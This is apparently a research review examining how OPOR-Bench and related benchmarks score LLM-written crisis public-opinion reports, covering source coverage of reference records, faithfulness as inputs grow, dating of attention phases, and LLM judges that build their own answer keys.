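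According to Kumar, the guidelines at the end of August called for scoring nine sections of each report against a reference report. The organisers would compare the wording, match individual bullet points and check whether the system gave the same confidence labels as the reference. They would then average the scores so that each crisis counted equally.

The official results rank the systems more simply, by the average of BERTScore and BLEURT, two automatic measures of how similar two texts are in meaning. Bullet-point matching became a secondary measure, and the official scoring software does not calculate agreement on confidence labels.

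A ranking based on similarity to a reference has the same weakness as OPOR-Bench's record, since a system's report can be faithful to the posts and still differ from the reference. The ranking may also miss errors that the record would catch. Changing "19 people died" to "21 people died" alters one word in a long report and would probably have little effect on its similarity score.

LT4CPR has an important advantage, however, because its reference reports cite tweets and the organisers already have a check that compares each reference with the tweets it cites. Kumar recommends publishing the results of this check alongside the rankings and extending it to all the tweets the systems received. If the tweets supported nearly everything in the references, a fact missing from a system's report would be a real omission.

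### How to settle the question

Researchers could settle the dispute over OPOR-Bench by measuring the source ceiling for each field in the record:

**source ceiling = events where the collection supports the record's value ÷ events where the record has a value**

A random sample of 100 of the 463 events would be enough. With, say, eight fields per event, that would require at most 800 checks. If the collection supported the record's death toll in 90 of the 100 events, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Software could find the likely passages, and people could decide whether they support the value. The work is feasible, since Yu and colleagues' three experts have already given more than 8,000 marks each.

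For each value, the checkers should note whether the collection supports it, gives only a different value or has nothing on the subject. They should also write down the latest value in the collection, because earlier and later articles may give different values.

The results could change which model looks best. Suppose the source collections contain the recorded death toll for 80 of 100 events. One model always reports the latest toll in its sources and matches the record 80 times. Another does the same for those 80 events but, for 15 of the others, gives the final toll from its training data, so it matches 95 times. Matching against the record ranks the second model higher, even though 15 of its death tolls have no support in its sources. Scoring the 20 events whose sources lack the recorded toll separately would show this.

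If the ceiling for a field were close to 100%, Yu and colleagues would be largely right about it. A match would nearly always have support in the sources, and a mismatch would usually mean that the model had made an error or left something out. A ceiling that high seems likely for the type of event and the country, and plausible for deaths. It is much less certain for causes and economic damage, because these often take months to establish and the news may have stopped covering the event by then.

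Where the ceiling is low, the researchers could use the audit notes to correct the record. For the invented flood, they would change the death toll to 19 and the cause to "under investigation". A report that matched those entries would be faithful to its sources, at least on those two facts.

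## Does more source material make reports less faithful?

Even when the sources contain every fact in the record, the model has to find those facts among hundreds of articles and posts. Experiments with large collections suggest that summaries omit more as the material grows. It is less clear whether they also contain more unsupported claims, and this varies a good deal between models.

### Two explanations

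One explanation is that a model may use its input less reliably as the input grows, whatever the text contains. If so, 30,000 tokens of tidy prose would reduce faithfulness about as much as 30,000 tokens of tweets, and the remedy would be a shorter input or a model that handles long inputs better.

The other explanation is that information distillation is hard in itself. In the invented flood, the latest toll is in one article, an older toll is in another, and the state of the investigation is in a single post. A real collection would add dozens of articles that repeat one toll or the other. The model has to work out which statements are about the same fact, which are out of date and which matter. Cutting the text would help only if it removed the repetition and kept the post about the investigation.

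A larger collection is usually both longer and messier, so most of the evidence does not separate the two.

### The size of the task

The average OPOR-Bench event is not very long by current standards:

**19.1 articles × 787 tokens + 401 posts × 43 tokens ≈ 32,000 tokens**

All five models that Yu and colleagues tested accept at least 128,000 tokens, and the source material for an average event fills about a quarter of that. But the material is spread over some 420 documents, most only a sentence or two long. If reports become less faithful as sources are added, scattered information seems a more likely cause than a lack of space.

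### OPOR-Bench's correlations

Yu and colleagues compared the amount of source material for each event with the scores for four parts of the report. They measured source material by the number of news articles for the title and summary, and by the number of tweets for the timeline and focus sections. The square of the correlation between amount and score is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

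| Part of the report | Compared with | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Articles | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Summary | Articles | −0.14 | 1.9% |
| Timeline | Tweets | +0.21 | 4.6% |
| Focus | Tweets | −0.44 | 19.5% |

Yu and colleagues read the two negative figures for articles as a sign of "information overload". The figures are weak evidence for this, because the relationship leaves unexplained 98% of the variation in summary scores and more than 99% in title scores. Only the result for the focus section is large enough to matter much.

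None of the four scores measures faithfulness, however. The title and summary scores come from the reference record. The focus section's scores depend on how fully it captures the topics, viewpoints and emotions in the posts, so they are closer to measuring coverage. The prompt specifies two or three viewpoints per group whether there are 50 posts or 1,000, so the focus section will leave more out for a busy event even if every sentence is accurate.

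To mark the focus section, GPT-4o must identify the main viewpoints in the posts, as the writer must, and it may do this less well when there are more posts. Part of the correlation of −0.44 could therefore come from worse marking.

### Ten to twenty articles, 700 tweets

Yu and colleagues found that titles and summaries scored best for events with 10 to 20 articles, a peak in the middle that a straight-line correlation can miss. They also found that above about 700 tweets, the trade-off between better timelines and worse focus sections became pronounced.

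Both numbers could be side effects of the type of event, since different types attract different amounts of coverage.

| Event type | Events | Average articles | Average tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 87 | 16.5 | 275 |
| Industrial accidents | 76 | 15.2 | 342 |
| Floods | 26 | 14.0 | 551 |
| Wildfires | 21 | 16.9 | 768 |
| Earthquakes | 17 | 20.7 | 761 |
| Cyclones | 120 | 21.3 | 401 |
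| Political crises | 22 | 24.6 | 114 |

Traffic and industrial accidents are the two highest-scoring types, and floods and wildfires are the two lowest. All four types average between 10 and 20 articles, but there are 163 accidents and only 47 floods and wildfires. Scores might therefore peak in that range because it contains so many accidents.

The tweet threshold has the same weakness. Only wildfires, earthquakes and a small group of other natural disasters average more than 700 tweets, while no type of human-caused crisis averages more than 455. So most events above the threshold are probably natural disasters, and every model did worse on those anyway.

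Because individual events vary, these averages show only that confounding is possible. Yu and colleagues do not report the same comparison within a single type of event. A better test would vary the number of posts about the same event. For example, researchers could take an event with 1,000 posts, give the model random samples of 100, 300 and 700 as well as the full set, and check each report's claims against the posts the model received. Until someone does this, an agency has little reason to cap its collections at 20 articles or 700 tweets.

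### Evidence that length matters

The most direct evidence for the first explanation is *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), which tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input was well within their stated limits. The drop was similar when the researchers put all the evidence immediately before the question, so neither failed retrieval nor the position of the evidence explains it.

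As a simple remedy, the same paper proposes having the model write out the relevant evidence before it answers, which turns a long task into a short one. For a crisis report, the model could first list the passages about deaths, causes and official statements, then write the summary from that list. The list would also help anyone checking the report. But the paper's tasks each had a definite answer that depended on a few passages, so they were much simpler than summarising 420 documents.

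Longer inputs can also lead to more invented answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, seven of the 35 models invented answers less than 10% of the time with 32,000 tokens of text, but none did with 200,000. The rate for Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, the best model at 200,000 tokens, rose only from 7.0% to 10.3%, and the rate for MiniMax M2 barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

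Other models did far worse. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* reports that the rate for GLM-4.6 jumped from 10.2% to 78.6%. For Mistral Large 3, it rose from 28.4% at 32,000 tokens to 40.0% at 128,000, then fell slightly to 36.4% at 200,000. The effect of length therefore varies by model.

Newer models also differ in how much the prompt's format matters as the text gets longer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on questions about one long text, including questions about facts that were not in it, using four prompt formats. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats grew from 11.7 percentage points at 256,000 tokens to 20.0 at 512,000. For Gemini Flash, which has the same official limit of a million tokens, it grew only from 5.0 to 6.7.

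Most of these tests used inputs several times longer than an OPOR-Bench event. The results are a reason for caution if an agency wants to give a model everything posted about a hurricane, but they are weaker evidence about a collection of 32,000 tokens. Recognising that a fact is missing is also only one part of writing a report.

### Evidence that the number of documents matters

To isolate the second explanation, researchers need to change the number of documents without changing their total length. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of the paragraphs contained the information needed for the answer, and the rest were on related subjects.

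The researchers removed some of the irrelevant paragraphs and extended the remaining ones with more text from their original pages to keep the total length the same. The useful information stayed in roughly the same position. If length were the only problem, the scores should not have changed.

Most models did worse with more documents. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% higher on average with fewer documents, although Qwen2 was unaffected. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia, the larger models' scores improved as the number of documents grew. Extra documents seem to do the most harm when their topic is close to that of the question.

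In a crisis collection, almost every document is about nearly the same thing. An article on last year's flood in the same valley, or on a different dam run by the same operator, would be a more dangerous distraction than an article about football. The experiment shows that the number of documents can matter separately from length, but it used small sets of documents and models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ now.

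### More documents, more omissions

In *From Single to Multi* (2024), Belem, Maekawa and colleagues studied summaries instead of short answers. Their documents came from *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), a benchmark usually called SummHay, which contains sets of 100 news articles or conversations. Language models generated these documents from a list of facts, with each fact appearing in at least six documents, so a scorer knows which facts a summary on a given subtopic should contain.

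Belem and colleagues tested five models on groups of two, three, four, five or ten of these documents, asking for a list of points about one subtopic. They measured recall and the hallucination rate, which they define as the share of a summary's points that matched none of the required facts.

Recall fell clearly as the number of documents grew. The hallucination rate changed little, by no more than about 5% for four of the models and by up to 10% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These results suggest that more material mainly leads to more omissions.

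The hallucination rates are as high as 45% for news and 75% for conversations, but any point that is not on the list counts as a hallucination, even a true statement about a different subtopic. When Belem and colleagues read more than 700 points by hand, they found that most of the errors were generic, repetitive or off the subject. Outright fabrications made up no more than 9% of any model's errors in the news summaries.

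A further 9% to 36% of the errors were hallucinations in the ordinary sense, which misrepresented something in the documents, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. These made up about 22% of GPT-4o's errors in its basic news summaries, and there were no fabrications. At that rate, even if 45% of its points had been errors, roughly one point in ten would have been unfaithful to the documents. This is a rough estimate because the researchers manually checked only pairs of documents.

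As the number of documents grew, the models generally became more likely to write summaries of subtopics that the documents never discussed, although Llama 3.1 changed little. Belem and colleagues also asked for summaries of such subtopics, and told the models to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 up to 79%.

The risk for a crisis report is therefore greatest when the collection is large but lacks the requested fact. If 400 posts argue about why a dam failed and none has reliable information, the model has plenty of material from which to make up a cause.

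SummHay is easier to summarise than coverage of a real crisis in at least two ways, because its facts never contradict one another and it has no social media posts. Revised death tolls and rumours could well lead to more unfaithful claims than there were in these experiments.

### Where the errors occur

Wan and colleagues compared summary sentences with the documents they appeared to draw on, and found that many models were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input than to the first and last. However, Mixtral did best on the first documents, and on SummHay, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the middle ones, though its average was lower than the other models'.

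They also had GPT-4o summarise the same documents in different orders. They treated the documents most similar to a reference summary as the most important, and put those at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The table shows the resulting faithfulness scores out of 100.

| Collection | Documents | Original order | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
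| MultiNews | 5 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| SummHay | 100 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The order of the documents made a difference of about three points with five news articles and nearly 22 points with 100 documents. With 100, it worked best to put the important ones last. An agency with a very large collection could try putting official statements and the latest articles last, but should test this on its own model.

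Wan and colleagues also added documents one at a time. On research papers, faithfulness fell at first and later recovered, perhaps because the models began to concentrate on the end of the input. On news articles, it rose steadily for most models. Some of that rise may come from counting only each sentence's highest score, since every extra article is another chance to match. Still, the result suggests that more articles don't always make a summary less faithful.

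Position matters in the output as well. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked models to summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens at up to 30% of their original length. They divided each summary into five equal parts and measured how far faithfulness dropped at the end:

**end drop = average score of the first four parts − score of the last part**

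Llama 3.1 8B's overall faithfulness did not trend downward as the input grew. It was 83.3% with 1,000 tokens of input and 86.8% with 8,000. With 8,000 tokens, the five parts of its summaries scored 76, 70, 72, 69 and 61, so the last part was about 11 points below the average of the first four. Longer summaries had less faithful endings, which suggests that the length of the report can matter more than the length of its sources, at least at this scale.

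Human-written summaries did not get worse towards the end, so the problem is not simply that summaries leave their least certain material until last. Mistral 7B was also about as faithful at the end as elsewhere. But Belem and colleagues found a similar decline in their lists of points, except among the first few points, which tended to be general introductions.

In an OPOR-Bench report, the account of public opinion comes just before the suggestions. A human checker who has time to read only part of a long report should read some of what follows the opening summary.

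### Combining facts across the whole collection

Some parts of a report depend on nearly everything in the collection. For example, to identify the dominant emotion among ordinary users, a model has to judge the emotion in hundreds of posts and then combine the results. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of task.

One half uses large sets of short texts, such as reviews, with dates and user names. The questions ask which category is the most common, for example, or whether it became more common after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of people playing the game Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells. A numerical answer earns partial credit:

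**score = 0.75^|correct answer − model's answer|**

An answer that is off by two therefore scores 0.56.

Most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens of input. Single game transcripts average 55,000 tokens and are the closest in length to an OPOR-Bench event. On these, GPT-5 scored about 59% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51%.

Most of the models' errors came from finding the relevant texts and combining them, rather than from judging individual texts. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category for every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. This is good evidence for the second explanation, because the models had trouble with distillation even when each text was easy to understand.

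Longer inputs lowered scores, sometimes because models left questions unanswered rather than answering them wrongly. With 256,000 tokens of input, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often responding that the task was impossible, and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the questions because it ran out of space while reasoning.

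A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of hallucination. An official would be better off with a model that declines to say what most people think than with one that guesses. Newer models may score much higher. But the results fit the pattern in OPOR-Bench, where the focus section, which depends most on combining many posts, has by far the strongest negative correlation with volume.

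### Writing the report in one pass or in sections

If large collections cause problems, dividing up the work is an obvious remedy. OPOR-Bench compares reports written in one pass with reports whose sections the model wrote separately. These are the average scores for all five models, from each of the two scoring models.

| Part of the report | GPT-4o: one pass | GPT-4o: separate | DeepSeek-V3: one pass | DeepSeek-V3: separate |
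|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 4.39 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| Summary | 3.58 | 3.47 | 4.15 | 4.06 |
| Timeline | 2.52 | 2.65 | 3.06 | 3.43 |
| Focus | 3.76 | 3.81 | 4.06 | 4.23 |
| Suggestions | 3.97 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.14 |
| **Overall** | **3.65** | **3.61** | **3.94** | **4.02** |

The scorers give different results for which method is better overall, but the same results for each part of the report. The title and summary score higher when written in one pass, while the timeline and focus section score higher when written separately. For the focus section, the difference is only 0.05 on a five-point scale under GPT-4o, whose scores are closer to the human experts'. The timeline's gain comes from its account of what happened in each phase, since its dates score equally poorly with both methods.

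Writing the title and summary separately also roughly halves the input for them, because the model reads only the news articles. The summary got slightly worse, though it should have improved if input length were a serious problem at this size. But the prompts differ in other ways. The separate one limits the summary to about 150 words, which may have lowered its score because the scoring rubric rewards detail.

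### Retrieving and grouping the sources first

A second remedy is to select the most relevant documents before the model writes. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, compared this with three other methods on collections of roughly 100 documents. The first gave the model the full text. In hierarchical merging, the model summarised each document and then merged the summaries in stages. In incremental updating, it read the documents one by one and revised a running summary.

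One of the researchers rated summaries of 62 SummHay collections without knowing which method had produced each one, and could pick more than one as the best or worst.

| Method | Rated best | Rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45 | 4 |
| Full text | 28 | 10 |
| Incremental updating | 18 | 21 |
| Hierarchical merging | 13 | 44 |

Retrieval did best, but the ratings measured how well systems chose the right content, not how faithful they were. SummHay also suits retrieval because each summary covers one subtopic, which the system can search for. On the two collections of real news, retrieval generally did no better than using the full text.

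Retrieval can make answers worse when they depend on the whole collection. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool for the game transcripts instead of the full text, its score fell by 16 to 18 points. Searching is a poor way to find out what most people are saying, though it may be a good way to find the latest death toll.

The retrieval system in Pratapa and Mitamura's comparison selected up to 32,000 tokens, the size of an average OPOR-Bench collection, so shortening such a collection might achieve little. Their other 2025 paper, *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025), estimates the best amount of text for each combination of retrieval system, model and dataset. This is another reason to doubt a universal limit on the number of articles.

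Removing repetition may be more useful than reducing length. *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-context Task* (2025) tested a method that chooses relevant passages unlike those already chosen. For questions about several documents, the method raised the share of answers found in the selected text by more than 10%. In the flood collection, such a method would select one article with the toll of 19, skip the next ten that repeat it, and leave room for the post about the investigation.

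It could also skip nearly all the posts that blame the dam operator, because they resemble one another. This would be fine for the summary, but writing the focus section requires knowing how common that opinion is. A system that removes duplicates should therefore keep a count of them.

Grouping similar documents avoids discarding any. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing academic surveys that sorts the sources into clusters, drafts an outline from each cluster and combines the outlines. It then writes a digest of every source to fit the outline, uses the digests to improve the outline, and writes the sections. The system used at least 32.9% more of the supplied references than the methods it was compared with, but citing more sources does not guarantee that the report contains the most important facts.

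### Merging summaries in stages

The evidence on hierarchical merging appears contradictory. Pratapa and Mitamura found that the early summaries often contained more of the important information than a summary of the full text, but merging removed much of it. The text became more abstract at each stage and lost names and numbers. "Nineteen people died" might become "the flood caused loss of life", which is faithful but almost useless to an official.

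Wan and colleagues found that merging also made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than a plain prompt did. Incremental updating had the same effect and tended to favour the first or last document.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had Llama 3.1 8B summarise a 7,000-token article in chunks and then merge the results. This reduced the drop in score at the end from 10.3 points to 2.0 and raised the average score across the five parts from about 72 to 77.

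The length of the summaries may explain the difference. The summaries in Yang and colleagues' test were well over 1,000 words long, so the final text could keep much of the detail from each chunk. Most summaries in Wan and colleagues' test were around 200 words, which meant compressing the material heavily and more than once. The tests also used different models. Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than GPT-4o, so shorter inputs could help it more.

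The summary in a public opinion report is only 100 to 150 words and needs exact figures, so merging in stages is a risky way to write it. If a collection is too large for any other method, the system could extract death tolls, dates and official statements from each document into a separate list and give the model that list at the final stage.

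## Why do reports fail on dates and phases?

The models' worst result on OPOR-Bench was an average of 1.25 out of 5 for dating when public attention to a crisis rose and fell. Few documents state these dates, so a list of dates taken from the documents would help little. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are bad at reasoning about time, but the way the benchmark sets and scores the dates could explain much of the result.

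### What a score of 1.25 means

The reference record has four of these dates for each event: the start of the incubation period, the start of the peak, and the start and end of the decline. The rubric gives every report one point, plus another for each date it gets right:

**date score = 1 + number of correct dates**

An average score of 1.25 therefore means 0.25 correct dates per report. With four dates to find, that is one date in sixteen. At least three quarters of the reports must have had no correct dates, since one correct date would have earned a 2. The models' averages were nearly equal, between about 1.2 and 1.3.

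Dates count for a third of the factual consistency score, so errors in them lower it a great deal, as seen in the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Part of the score | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Title | 4.37 |
| Summary | 3.65 |
| Timeline dates | 1.28 |
| **Average of all three (published score)** | **3.10** |
| **Average without the dates** | **4.0** |

The 4.0 is higher than the 3.8 given earlier because the title counts for half of the score. Either way, Gemini's score is close to the 3.99 it got for its account of public opinion. The other models gain almost as much as Gemini when the dates are left out, and the ranking stays the same.

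### The case that models can't find turning points

Yu and colleagues attribute errors on dates and phases to the need to identify "inflection points in data trends". A post may mention that the river burst its banks on Tuesday, but is unlikely to state that the peak period of public attention began then. To date that period, the model has to work out how many posts appeared each day and find where the trend changed.

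This is plausible, since models also did badly when Bertsch and colleagues asked them to count and combine facts from many short texts. *TSRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about data over time, includes a tool that finds sudden shifts with a formula, because a model may struggle to infer them from the raw numbers. The formula flags a day if:

**|change in posts since the day before| > 2 × standard deviation of all the daily changes**

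Suppose the invented flood begins on day 1 and produces these posts.

| Day | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3 | 4 | 3 | 83 | 90 | 60 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

The threshold is about 61. The rise of 80 on day 1 exceeds it, so the formula detects the start of the peak. It doesn't detect the decline, because the largest daily fall is 30, which is below the threshold.

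An analyst with the same table could start the decline on day 3, when the number of posts first drops, or on day 4, when it first falls below half the maximum. The analyst could end the decline on day 7, when posts fall below a tenth of the maximum, or treat it as ongoing because posts have not returned to their level before the flood. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) notes that no single algorithm is best at finding such shifts in every kind of data. Its system uses algorithms to detect the shifts and a language model to explain them.

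A model that defines the phases differently from the annotators could therefore count every post correctly and still get three of the four dates wrong.

### The case that the yardstick is at fault

The annotators had an important advantage over the models because their software showed them a chart of tweet volume alongside the documents, while the models received the posts as text. Annotators could find a peak on the chart in seconds, but a model would have to sort and count 400 posts to find it.

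The data are also sparse. The 401 posts collected over about five weeks amount to about 11 a day, and political crises average only three a day. Most posts probably appear during the peak, so very few are left for dating the end of the decline.

More seriously, the models may not have been told to give these dates. The printed prompt for writing the timeline on its own asks for a paragraph on each phase, covering the main developments and how opinion changed, but not for the dates when each phase begins and ends. A model could follow those instructions well, write that "discussion grew rapidly in the days after the flood", and score 1.

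The rubric doesn't specify how close a date has to be to the reference date. A correct timeline "correctly reflects or aligns with" the reference dates, which could mean the exact day or the same week. For the invented flood, if a report starts the decline on day 4 instead of day 3, one scorer might give it a point and another might not.

The phases are partly a convention. In the journal version, Yu and colleagues explain that established theories often use four phases, which separate the outbreak from the spread of discussion. They merge these two because crises develop so quickly. A sudden accident, such as a train crash, might also have no real incubation period, since nobody discusses it before it happens.

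Reports that always gave the event's own date as the start of the peak in public attention might have scored higher than those of all five models. OPOR-Bench has 180 traffic accidents, industrial accidents and earthquakes, which make up 39% of its events. If attention to these peaked from the day they happened, such reports would average at least 1.39. The models usually got the time and place of the event roughly right, so their lower scores suggest that many reports left out the date of the peak, or that the annotators placed it on a different day.

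Neither version of the paper settles these points. The prompt includes an example timeline, which might contain boundary dates, but the paper prints only a placeholder for it. The printed prompt also omits the timeline instructions for writing the whole report in one pass. According to the journal version, the complete prompts come with the dataset, which is available only on request.

### Two scorers that disagree about a count

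The two models that scored the reports gave very different counts of correct dates for the same reports and reference dates, even though this count should be the most objective part of the evaluation.

| Scorer | Written in one pass | Written in sections | Implied share of dates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 1.25 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.52 | 3.34 | 48% |

DeepSeek-V3 may have accepted approximate dates, but this is unlikely to fully explain its scores, because they correlated only 0.18 with those of human experts, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o.

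The experts' average score can be estimated from how far each model's scores were from theirs, assuming that each model's average was about the same on the 500 reports the experts read as on the full set. GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' by 0.45 points on average, so the experts' average was at most 1.25 + 0.45, or 1.70. DeepSeek-V3's differed by 1.36, so the experts' average was at least 2.93 − 1.36, or 1.57. On that assumption, the experts found between 14% and 18% of the dates correct, which is poor but more than twice GPT-4o's figure.

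Even the three experts, who had helped write the rubric, did not fully agree on how many of the four dates matched. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, slightly lower than for any part of the summary, although the summary requires more judgement. This measure tends to fall when nearly all the scores are the same, as they probably were here, but the experts should still have been able to agree on such a simple count.

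A program could score the four dates better. If the model gave them in a fixed format, the program would only need to subtract them from the reference dates and count how many were exact, within three days or missing. In the journal version, Yu and colleagues suggest adding "verifiable modules" because a model that scores reports may miss mistakes about time that it would make itself.

### How timeline research scores dates

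Officials probably have more use for the dates of developments, such as when a dam failed or an agency revised the death toll, than for the dates of a crisis's phases. An official who reads the report at the height of the crisis doesn't need an end date for the decline, which hasn't happened yet.

Research on timeline summarization tests dates of this kind. A system reads news articles on a topic and lists the important dates with a short account of what happened on each. The usual measure, which *Examining the State-of-the-Art in News Timeline Summarization* (2020) calls Date F1, compares the dates with those in a human-written timeline:

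**Date F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose a journalist's timeline of the flood covers days 1, 3, 6 and 10, and a model's covers days 1, 3 and 5. Two of the model's three dates match the journalist's, so precision is 67%. Those two are half of the journalist's four dates, so recall is 50%, and Date F1 is 0.57. The entry for day 5 gets no credit even if it describes what happened on day 6.

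*Unfolding the Headline* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a score that gives partial credit in such cases. It pairs entries with similar text and nearby dates, then reduces the credit as the gap between the dates grows.

Several recent systems report Date F1 on the same test sets. T17 and Crisis supply a fixed collection of news articles, while Open-TLS requires the system to search the web. *Who's important?* (Sim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks events partly by the people and organisations involved. *TimelineReasoner* (Zhang, Li and Dou, 2026) has a model look for gaps in its draft timeline and search for more articles to fill them. *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a model extract the main facts from each article before summarising it.

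| System | Model | Crisis | T17 | Open-TLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATEWISE (2020) | No language model | 0.295 | 0.544 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Best of those tested | 0.323 | 0.522 | 0.343 |
| Sim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.590 | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.541 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 0.351 | 0.545 | 0.377 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | – | 0.410 |

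T17 is easier than Crisis partly because its timelines are denser. They average 36 dates over 212 days, so picking 36 days at random would score about 0.17. Crisis timelines average 29 dates over 343 days, so picking 29 days at random would score about 0.08.

GPT-4o did far better in the study by Sim and colleagues than in OPOR-Bench, where it got about 8% of the phase dates right. The comparison is rough, because Sim and colleagues built a system around the model and told it how many dates to return. Still, GPT-4o could often find the right dates when asked to date events described in the articles.

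The way these systems work gives some support to Yu and colleagues' explanation. When Wu and colleagues gave a model the articles and asked for a timeline, it scored 0.182 on Crisis, compared with 0.323 for their full system. Lyu and colleagues use a program to choose the dates, ranking them by how often the articles mention them and how many article summaries describe the same event. Models may well need this kind of help to judge which dates in a large collection matter.

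Date F1 does not measure faithfulness because it does not check what a timeline says about each date. A timeline could have every date right and still give the wrong death toll for one of them. Lyu and colleagues had volunteers check model-written summaries of 1,500 articles and found unfaithful content in 28.6% of the summaries. When a model combined several articles' accounts of one date, 23.7% of the combined accounts left out important information.

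*CrisisLTLSum* (Rajaby Faghihi, Alhafni and colleagues, 2022) builds timelines from social media without dividing them into phases. It covers 10,610 tweets about 1,000 local crises, such as wildfires and traffic accidents. Three workers read each timeline and decided whether each tweet added a new, relevant fact, which 4,303 did. Whether a tweet adds a new fact is a much clearer question than when public attention began to decline, and the same test could work for the developments listed in a public opinion report.

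### How to decide between the explanations

The easiest first step would be to search the existing reports for boundary dates. If most of them contain none, the score of 1.25 is weak evidence of whether models can find turning points.

The next step would be to measure how well people choose the dates. Yu and colleagues' annotators each chose them alone before comparing answers with a partner. The share of dates on which they agreed before comparing would be a fair target for a model, but the paper doesn't report it. If two people with a chart picked the same day only half the time, we shouldn't expect a model to do much better.

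Researchers could find out what holds the models back by removing one possible cause at a time. *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao et al., 2026) did something similar with a system that picks out relevant events, dates them and groups repeated mentions. On timelines about crises such as earthquakes and fires, the system scored 42.9 out of 100 with DeepSeek-V3. Supplying the correct dates raised the score to 52.4, while supplying the correct choice of events raised it to 69.8. Choosing the wrong events therefore lowered the score more than dating them wrongly.

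For OPOR-Bench, researchers could add the following to the prompt one after another, with a program scoring the dates each time.

| Addition to the prompt | What a large improvement would mean |
|---|---|
| A request for the four dates in a fixed format | The models had been leaving the dates out |
| A precise definition of each boundary | They had been dividing the phases differently |
| The number of posts on each day | They had been unable to count the posts |

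Fifty events would give 200 dates for each version of the prompt, enough to detect a large improvement. If the models still failed on events where the annotators had agreed from the start, even with all three additions, Yu and colleagues would be right that the models can't recognise a turning point. If the daily counts produced most of the improvement, the remedy would be to have a program count the posts before the model writes the timeline.

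## Can a summary of what people are saying be checked?

A program can count the posts on each day of a crisis, but a summary of public opinion depends on what those posts mean. One or two posts are enough to support the claim "Residents blame the dam operator", whether or not the operator was at fault.

A claim such as "Most residents blame the dam operator" is harder to check because it is about proportions, and no single post is good evidence for it. A checker that looks for one supporting passage might reject the claim even if it is true, or accept it because one angry resident wrote "everyone here blames the operator".

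### What the Opinion-Miner scores

OPOR-Bench checks this part of the report with its Opinion-Miner, in which a language model compares the report with the posts and gives four scores, without using the reference record. The averages below cover all five models and both writing methods, with GPT-4o as the scorer.

| Mark | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-events | The timeline has all the major developments in every phase | It misses the key developments in all three phases | 3.92 |
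| Core topics | All the main topics and disputes, with the views of the public and institutions kept apart | The core topics are missing | 3.83 |
| Representative statements | "Highly representative statements" from both groups | No specific statements from either group | 3.72 |
| Emotions and motives | The right emotional tone and an "insightful analysis" of motives | The wrong tone and no valid analysis | 3.81 |

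The first mark counts for half of the published score for public opinion, and the other three share the rest.

None of the marks tests whether words such as "most" or "a few" are right, or whether quotations appear in the posts. Yu and colleagues ask the writing model for direct excerpts where possible, but an invented remark that sounds like something residents would say could still earn a 5 for representative statements. Unfaithful writing may even earn a higher mark for motives, since people rarely explain in a post why they are angry, and an "insightful" explanation may go beyond what they wrote.

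### The judge's own answer key

Nobody has written down the correct account of public opinion for each event, so the judge has to work it out from the posts. For sub-events, it lists the main developments in each phase, based on recurring topics, emotional peaks, public reactions and official statements, and then compares the timeline with that list. For the other three marks, it compares the report with the viewpoints, statements and feelings it finds in the posts.

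Having the judge write the answer keys avoids writing 463 of them by hand, but any mistake in a key carries over into the marks. Suppose the judge overlooks several residents who defended the dam operator. A report that also overlooks them could get full marks, while a report that includes them would get no credit for it. This is most likely when the same model writes and judges the report, as when GPT-4o marks its own, because it may misread the same posts both times. GPT-4o's marks were close to the human experts', so it probably did not misread most collections badly.

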